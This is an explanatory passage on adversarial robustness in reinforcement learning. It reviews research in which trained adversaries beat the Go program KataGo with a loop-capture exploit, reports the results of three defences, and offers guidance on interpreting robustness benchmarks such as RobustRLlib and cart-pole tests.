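Most of the agents in these tests had modest ability, and much stronger agents might be more robust. The Go program KataGo offers a way to check this. It is the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, and is far better than any human in normal play. An opponent with an unfamiliar style is a new context for KataGo.

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary plays only legal moves, and amateurs can beat it. But KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a closed loop, and the adversary learned to create such groups and capture them. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, though 64 are enough for superhuman play. One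 of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. For the third, they trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the vulnerability. The table gives the results of attackers trained against the defended programs.

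| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New attack without loops | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
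| Vision transformer | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of the first two defences worked against the attacks used in training. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary after its developers added the known positions to its training, and the program trained over the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier adversaries. New adversaries then beat both programs, often with another version of the loop attack. People can barely tell these versions apart and find them all easy to handle, but what the programs learned about one version did not carry over to the next.

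The attackers also used much less computing power than had gone into the program they defeated. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5% as much. More search made attacks harder but did not stop them. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, the first attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 16 times as many search steps.

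The transformer results rule out the usual network type as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces positions those copies avoid. They found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computing power than finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. Faster ways to find varied attacks might therefore still produce a robust program.

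These results concern the worst case over all possible opponents, with no limit on how far an opponent's play can depart from normal, so they don't show that KataGo would fail under a small perturbation of the kind studied in robust MDPs. But they are strong evidence that excellent average performance, even with some adversarial training, doesn't imply good worst-case performance. In principle, a Go player could have both, since a perfect player would do well against everyone.

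In July 2026 the professional player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), and won the second game by protecting that lead with careful conventional play. The match therefore provides little evidence about adversarial attacks. In August the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is consistent with the earlier research, but it isn't a test of a particular program.

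### How to read a robustness test

A policy can look robust only because its attackers are weak, as Andam and colleagues found with their 2,328 attackers. The separately trained Go adversary won 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 search steps, while the adversary from the last round won 42% against the same program with 16 times as much search. Results are more useful when researchers report whether the attackers trained against the defended policy, how much computing power they used and what they could see. Tseng and colleagues' attackers could query the program's network but not access its weights. The observation attacks in RobustRLlib search for the reading that most changes the policy's current action. They ignore what happens later in the episode, so they are probably weaker than a learned adversary.

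The undisturbed score matters just as much. In Glossop and colleagues' tests, RARL with its strongest adversary had an error of 6.8 on the usual cart-pole and 6.3 with the parameters multiplied by 1.5. Ordinary PPO had an error of 0.2 on the usual cart-pole, so the RARL agent was poor in both conditions. A graph showing only the change in error would make it look perfectly robust.

Severity levels need a similar check, because a higher level isn't always a larger change. For one robot arm in RobustRLlib, the four levels multiply motor strength by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2, so the last is the mildest when measured as a ratio. The first two levels for the same arm's build are 0.8 and 1.2, which are equally far from normal. A larger change isn't always harder, either. PPO's error on the cart-pole was 17.3 when the parameters were 1.5 times their usual values, but only 6.9 when they were 8 times as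 large. The most informative scales include measurements from real equipment. In their tests of π0.5, Chen and colleagues used records from the physical robot to place its delay of 83 milliseconds at the second of four levels. A policy that fails at that level will probably fail on the robot, but failure at the fourth level may never matter.

Averages can hide the failures that robust methods are supposed to prevent. RobustRLlib's main scores are means over configurations, so the robust methods' lead of 5 to 10 points doesn't show that they have a better worst case. In Go, if one opponent in a thousand used the original loop attack, an undefended KataGo that beat everyone else would still win 99.9% of its games. Averaging over time can also hide failures. Glossop and colleagues' main score divides an episode's reward by its number of steps, so a pole that falls early lowers the score less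 than it would if the score were the total reward.

The return may also not measure everything the designer cares about. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a robot arm had to open a drawer under physical conditions outside its training range. Domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that adds a safety limit, both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the set limit in 84% of episodes, compared with none for domain randomisation.
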